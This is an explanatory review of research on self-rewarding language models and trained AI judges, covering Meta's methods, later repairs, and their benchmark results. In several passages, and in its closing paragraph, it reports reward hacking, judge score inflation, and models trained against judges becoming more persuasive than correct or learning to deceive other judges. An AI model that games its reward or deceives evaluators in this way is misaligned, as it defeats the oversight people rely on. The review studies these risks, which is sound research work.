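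GPT-4 also graded the comparisons with the SFT baseline. As a human check, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three of them voted on each pair. Models from later rounds did better, as they had in GPT-4's grading. This is useful support, but the sample was small and the judges had a stake in the outcome. An answer twice the usual length may also have revealed which model wrote it.

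The training also relied on Llama 2-Chat to write prompts, so some of the human feedback used to train that model could have indirectly influenced the loop. The self-rewarding models could probably have written the prompts themselves. When Yuan and colleagues had them try, all 30 attempts produced usable prompts, although the later models tended to go on and answer them.

The researchers used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, and did not try to replace it in that role. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. A developer relying only on the model's own scores would have needed another way to choose the stopping point, and might have stopped too late.

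### Could errors feed on themselves?

Alignment researchers discussed the paper surprisingly little, given that it describes a model changing its own training signal. In a short LessWrong post, one writer called it a significant step towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. The writer worried that a deceptive model could give itself training data that made it more deceptive, and that chance errors in grading could push later models in strange directions, but admitted to not having thought about it much.

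The second worry seems weaker than the first, because random errors favour one kind of answer about as often as another and should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while a consistent bias does not. If a judge slightly prefers confident answers to honest ones, most of the affected pairs will reward confidence, and the model trained on them will grade the next round. After the first round, no human judgement enters the training data to correct this. The increasing length of the answers may be a mild example, though Yuan and colleagues did not establish that the judge's preferences caused it. They listed reward hacking as an open question, and without a safety evaluation there is no evidence on whether deception would grow in the same way.

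The shrinking gains are some evidence against runaway improvement, at least for this model and these prompts. They are weaker evidence against drift, because a model can keep changing after it stops improving.

Researchers who work on RLHF raised a more serious criticism, questioning whether the model had improved at all. On the podcast Interconnects in early 2024, Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, said that papers on self-rewarding were probably overfitting to AlpacaEval 2. He argued that RLHF is very good at matching a style, and that a model that writes like OpenAI's will win more of the benchmark's comparisons. His guest, Louis Castricato, was "extremely skeptical" of such papers for the same reason, but expected the approach to do very well once researchers found better heuristics and more diverse data.

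The benchmark could have influenced the training in one way, because Claude 2 compared checkpoints using AlpacaEval's evaluation prompt. But this only affected which checkpoint the researchers kept, so it is unlikely to explain a doubling of the win rate.

Lambert also credited the paper with being the first to show a real signal on AlpacaEval 2, which he took as evidence of a strong optimiser but not of a useful model. He judges a new method by whether someone releases a model that people use. He guessed that a released self-rewarding model would sometimes give superb answers but be less robust and behave oddly.

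### Keeping human researchers involved

In a December 2025 position paper, Jason Weston, Self-Rewarding's senior author, and Jakob Foerster call self-improvement "fraught with danger", from misuse to misalignment. They list Self-Rewarding as an example of a model that generates its own reward. For this kind of work, they give two open issues, which are ensuring that the model's values are aligned and checking that its judgements are reliable.

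Weston and Foerster argue that developers should instead aim for "co-improvement", which means building AI to do research with people. Humans and AI would choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyse errors together. They expect this to find important new methods faster than autonomous self-improvement would, and to give people more chances to steer. They also worry that a fully autonomous system could pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard for human needs.

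This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when Weston and his co-authors presented human feedback as a possible bottleneck. The two positions are compatible, since people could stop labelling answers and still direct the research. Researchers were closely involved in the Self-Rewarding work, choosing the rubric after an alternative failed and noticing that the answers were getting longer.

The claim that co-improvement would be faster is much harder to assess, because the position paper offers no experiments. Weston and Foerster expect that co-improvement, if it succeeds, will also produce a superintelligent system able to improve itself. The safety benefit therefore depends on what people manage to do before then, and on developers choosing to keep them involved even when removing them would be quicker.

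Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar doubt in issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He thought automated AI research was probably close, and that the researchers were perhaps "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" and expressing their anxiety as a position paper.

### Two repairs from 2025

Other groups tried to make the model's judgements more reliable. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, used the fact that a model trained with DPO contains two reward signals. One is the verdict it gives when prompted as a judge, and the other is the reward implied by DPO's formula, which is higher for answers that training has made more likely. In a self-rewarding Mistral-7B, the two signals disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected by chance.

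Their repair has the model predict a preference with both signals at every training step:

loss = (1 if the signals agree, otherwise 0) × DPO loss + α × inconsistency penalty

The first term trains the model only on pairs where both signals rank the same answer higher. The second term, weighted by α, pushes the two predictions to be closer together and more confident. The researchers set α to 1, averaged the judge's predictions over four prompts and, in some rounds, penalised length.

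Over three rounds, this raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding left it almost unchanged (10.65% to 10.74%), and training with a separate reward model raised it from 10.2% to 15.9%. The gain is large even after correcting for length, though the answers still doubled in length. However, agreement between the signals is only a partial check, because both come from the same model and can share a mistake. The repair also did not improve mathematical accuracy, which stayed at about 36.5% on GSM8K.

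In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked directly on mathematics. They argued that a single score for a long solution is too crude. In a test, GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions had an agreement of only 0.32 with human evaluation, while its comparisons between two individual steps reached 0.88.

Their model therefore judges each step of a solution as it writes it. It generates six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

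After three rounds of training with stepwise judging, a 72-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With plain self-rewarding, it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved under both methods, by 4.4 points with stepwise judging and 1.2 without.

The larger model's result is less certain than the averages suggest. About four-fifths of its improvement came from two small competition tests, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions), where it got eight more answers right in total. It gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on the other four benchmarks.

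The method also needed far more help at the start than Meta's did. OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 existing solutions into steps and wrote the judgements for more than 4,000 training examples. The 72-billion-parameter model judged steps correctly 95.6% of the time after this preparation, and still did so after three rounds of self-training.

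## Training the judge: Meta-Rewarding and Self-Taught Evaluators

After its first round, Self-Rewarding trains a model only on pairs of answers, so the model's grading improves further only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from July 2024, treats this as the method's main limitation. If the answers improve but the judge doesn't, progress can stall, or the model may start to exploit the judge's mistakes.

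To train a judge, a developer needs examples of good and bad judgments. Meta's researchers tried two ways of getting them without collecting new human labels. In Meta-Rewarding, the model compares its own judgments and picks the better one. This works for any prompt and trains the judge on the kind of answers it will grade, but the same model's opinion is the only evidence that a judgment is good. Self-Taught Evaluators, published a month later, builds pairs in which one answer should be worse because of how it was made. The judge's verdicts can then be checked against how the pair was built instead of the model's opinion, but the pairs are artificial.

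### Comparing judgments

The seed model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model from 2024. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from Self-Rewarding, which came from human rankings. They then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each. In the first two rounds, the same model did three jobs:

1. It wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. It graded each answer 11 times with Self-Rewarding's five-point rubric. The average was the answer's score, and the scores determined a preference pair of answers.
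3. It took the answer whose 11 scores varied most, compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, and said which had applied the rubric better. The paper calls the model in this role a meta-judge.

DPO then trained the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments together.

Because the meta-judge can favour whichever judgment comes first, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. If 60 of every 100 wins went to the judgment in first place, a win from there counted 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. They converted the weighted wins into Elo scores, a kind of rating familiar from chess, by finding the scores that best fit this formula:

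probability that judgment m beats judgment n = σ(Elo of m − Elo of n)

A judgment that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. The researchers paired the highest-scoring judgment, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. The meta-judge also tended to pick longer judgments, so they dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters, or 1,000 in the second round.

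### Length control

To stop answers from growing as they had in Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. A parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the scores must be:

chosen = the shortest answer scoring at least (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score

rejected = the longest answer scoring at most (1 − ρ) × lowest score + ρ × highest score

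Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4. The first threshold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and the second is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Two answers are above 4.2, one scoring 5 with 2,400 characters and the other 4.6 with 1,700. Two are below 3.8, one scoring 3.7 with 2,600 characters and the other 3 with 1,200. Choosing by score alone would make the 2,400-character answer preferred over the 1,200-character one, which would teach the model to write more. With length control, the 1,700-character answer is preferred over the 2,600-character one. But the gap in score is then 0.9 points instead of 2, so the judge is more likely to have put the two answers in the wrong order.

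The researchers raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. The final model's answers averaged 2,003 characters, against 1,899 for the seed model. Without length control in the last round, they would have averaged 2,212.

### What judge training added

The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The initial fine-tuning on human-ranked judging examples raised it to 25.5%. With four rounds of self-rewarding and length control, but no judge training, it reached 35.5%. Training the judge therefore accounts for about four of the 16.5 points gained.

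Even those four points are uncertain. The two versions used different length settings, and the version without judge training reached 35.8% when the researchers raised its ρ to 0.3 in the last round. The lead was only 0.6 points after the third round and grew to four in the fourth, when neither version was training its judge. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points.

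Still, the overall result is impressive for such a small model. It slightly exceeded SPPO's 38.8%. SPPO is a similar method that starts from the same Llama model but uses a separate reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. As with Self-Rewarding, performance in mathematics improved only slightly.

### How the meta-judge went wrong

In the first round, the meta-judge chose the judgment that gave the higher score in 63.0% of cases. After one round of training, it did so in 97.7%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%.

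Both judgments in a pair grade the same answer, so a meta-judge that always favours the higher score trains the judge to give higher scores, but not to recognise which answers deserve them. On a fixed set of answers from the seed model, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, despite instructions to award whole points. The researchers saw some benefit in this, because fractions can separate answers near the top of the scale. But they acknowledge that this upward drift made scores bunch at the maximum sooner and left the judge less able to tell answers apart, which is close to the problem they had set out to solve. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

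Whether the judge improved depends on the test. One test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the model's choice of its best and worst answers out of seven. The final model's agreement rate was 64.50%, against 64.44% without judge training. Another test used 170 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had chosen the better one. Agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it, but the seed model had already scored 56.0% before any further training.

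The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the end. The researchers suggest that it fell because the model's own answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. If so, the judge's skill does not transfer well to text unlike its own.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* nevertheless concludes that self-improvement without human feedback is "a promising direction for achieving super alignment", meaning the alignment of AI systems more capable than people. The evidence for this is thin. The answers did improve, but most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. Super alignment would need a judge that works where people can't check it, and this judge's agreement with human rankings showed no net improvement. The judge had also learned to grade from human-ranked examples, and its scores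 inflated within two rounds, even on answers that people could still grade themselves.

Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, review this and later work. They consider meta-judging promising, partly because combining the verdicts of different judges can reduce position bias. But they conclude that stacking layers of models has limited value, since the models have similar biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

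### Answers to slightly altered questions

Wang and colleagues trained their judge on more reliable data. They took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept 20,582 that required reasoning. For each prompt, Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote an ordinary answer, then altered the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the new version.

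Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and Mixtral answers "six minutes, then cold water". The altered question asks about a firm yolk, and the answer is "ten minutes, then cold water". The two answers are equally clear and long, so a judge that goes by style alone can't tell that the second is the wrong answer to the user's question.

The current judge then sees the original question with both answers in random order and writes 15 judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. The researchers keep one judgment at random from those that pick the six-minute answer, and drop the example if none do. They fine-tune on the judgments they kept, and the resulting judge writes the judgments for the next round. As the judge improves, it should get more of the difficult pairs right, so more of them enter the training data. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the seed model,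 Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rather than from the previous judge.

Altering the question also worked better than simply asking for a bad answer, with RewardBench scores of 83.8 and 80.7 after one round.

The filter checks the verdict but not the reasoning, and it relies on the second answer being worse. In the paper's example, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers correctly give 35%, and the judge picks one because it uses the phrase "percentage difference" instead of "percentage calculation". Training on such examples could teach a judge to look for trivial reasons to prefer one answer.

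### Matching human labels

Over five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3. When Wang and colleagues ran the same loop on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2, the score peaked at 87.0. A conventional reward model trained on the same human labels scored slightly higher than both, at 88.8. The artificial pairs were about as useful as human labels, at least by this measure.

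But RewardBench may make the method look better than it is. The score rose most on the harder chat prompts, from 58.9 to 84.2. Some of the wrong answers to those prompts respond to a slightly different question, as do the wrong answers in the training data. This similarity would not explain the gain on safety prompts, from 69.2 to 91.5. The reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although the researchers had selected the training prompts for reasoning.

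Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only slightly, from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge had little room to improve because the seed model already agreed with people almost as often as people agree with each other. On HelpSteer2's human ratings, where the seed model started lower, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

The name "self-taught" also overstates the judge's independence. In the main experiment, Mixtral wrote the answer pairs and the first round of judgments, and that round produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench. When Llama wrote and judged the answers instead, it scored 81.4 after one round, compared with 83.9 using Mixtral's data, so the method can work without Mixtral, but less well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the seed model must already be "reasonably aligned" to human preferences, because otherwise its first judgments would be little use.

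### Judges that plan and reason

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write an evaluation plan before comparing two answers. The plan is based only on the prompt, so the judge can't tailor its criteria to favour one answer. It then applies the plan to both answers and gives a verdict. For each training example, the researchers sampled five plans and had the judge carry out each one eight times. They then used DPO to train it to favour the attempts that reached the right verdict over those that didn't.

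EvalPlanner trained on about 22,000 pairs. Most came from altered questions, and the rest paired solutions to maths problems, where the worse solution had the wrong final result. It scored 93.9 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version of Self-Taught Evaluator.

A judge can gain a lot on RewardBench but almost nothing on harder questions. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer in both orderings of the two answers. The older Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3, lower than the 50.3 of Llama 3.1 70B without any judge training. EvalPlanner scored 50.9 when Saha and colleagues trained it from that Llama model, and 56.6 when they trained it from the newer Llama 3.3, which scored 48.6 without that training.

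*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of artificial pairs but replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. During training, it learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was judging against that reference.

They also tested judges on two large sets of answer pairs. In one, the better answer is verifiably correct, and in the other, it is the one that users of Chatbot Arena preferred. The 70-billion-parameter J1 improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on correctness, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on users' preferences. The other judges in this line show a similar pattern:

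| Judge | RewardBench, before and after training | Agreement with people, before and after training | Source of human verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Rewarding, 8B | – | 62.8%, 63.0% | Open Assistant |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4, 88.3 | 77.8%, 78.9% | MT-Bench |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4, 88.3 | 65.5%, 71.0% | HelpSteer2 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 85.4, 93.8 | 65.9%, 65.6% | Chatbot Arena |
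| J1, 70B | 85.4, 93.3 | 65.9%, 66.3% | Chatbot Arena |
| J1, 8B | 69.5, 85.7 | 56.4%, 60.3% | Chatbot Arena |

A developer can build a pair of answers in which one is wrong or misses the question, so a judge can learn to spot such faults without human labels. It is much harder to build a pair of acceptable answers in which people will reliably prefer one. Agreement with people did rise for the small J1 judge, which started only a little above chance. The larger judges may also have been near a limit set by how much users disagree with each other, since DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached only 68.0%.

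### How much judging ability is already there

These judges improved after training on tens of thousands of examples or fewer, which suggests that the seed models could already judge to some extent. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base for this ability. After seeing a few examples, the model answered prompts and predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most likely predictions 77% of the time. After training on 160 examples, this rose to 88%.

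The study compares the 77% with a chance rate of 50%, for picking five of the ten scores at random. That rate is easy to beat because GPT-5.4 doesn't use all ten scores equally often, so a model could exceed it by always predicting the five most common ones. The improvement from so few examples is better evidence, and it fits LIMA's idea that training after pretraining mostly brings out abilities a model already has. But all the graders were AI models, so the results don't show whether the ability matches human judgment. The 160 examples also needed scores from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model.

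Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, propose a five-level scale for describing how much such methods still depend on people. At the first level, people supply an answer or verdict for every training example. At the second, a reward model or judge applies human standards to many examples. At the third, the feedback comes mainly from something other than human judgment, such as a model's confidence or the outcome of running a program. At the fourth, the system also generates its own tasks, and at the fifth, the model, its tasks and its feedback all develop together in a loop.

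They place Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding and Self-Taught Evaluators on the border between the second and third levels. These methods remove human preference labels from parts of training, but many still use starting data, prompts or a grading format made by people.

### Training against a judge that keeps learning

Most of this work tested judges on fixed sets of answers, but Meta-Rewarding's original argument was about training, where the judge has to keep up with an improving model. *J-Zero* (2026) supports that argument. It trains a model that sets tasks, a model that solves them and a judge, all without starting data. The judge learns from pairs that include answers below the solver's current level and pairs that include answers better than the solver can write in a single attempt. Scores rose through all ten rounds, by 9.5 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 11.2 points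 on those without. Two earlier self-play methods had peaked in the second round. Continuing to train the judge also led to better results than keeping it fixed, and removing the pairs with better answers lowered scores the most, by 1.6 points.

Other results are less encouraging. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a model trained against a judge that has no reference answers can become more persuasive instead of more accurate, and that combining several judges' scores does not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' performance on fixed tests was a poor guide to their value in training, and that models trained against reasoning judges learned to deceive other judges too.
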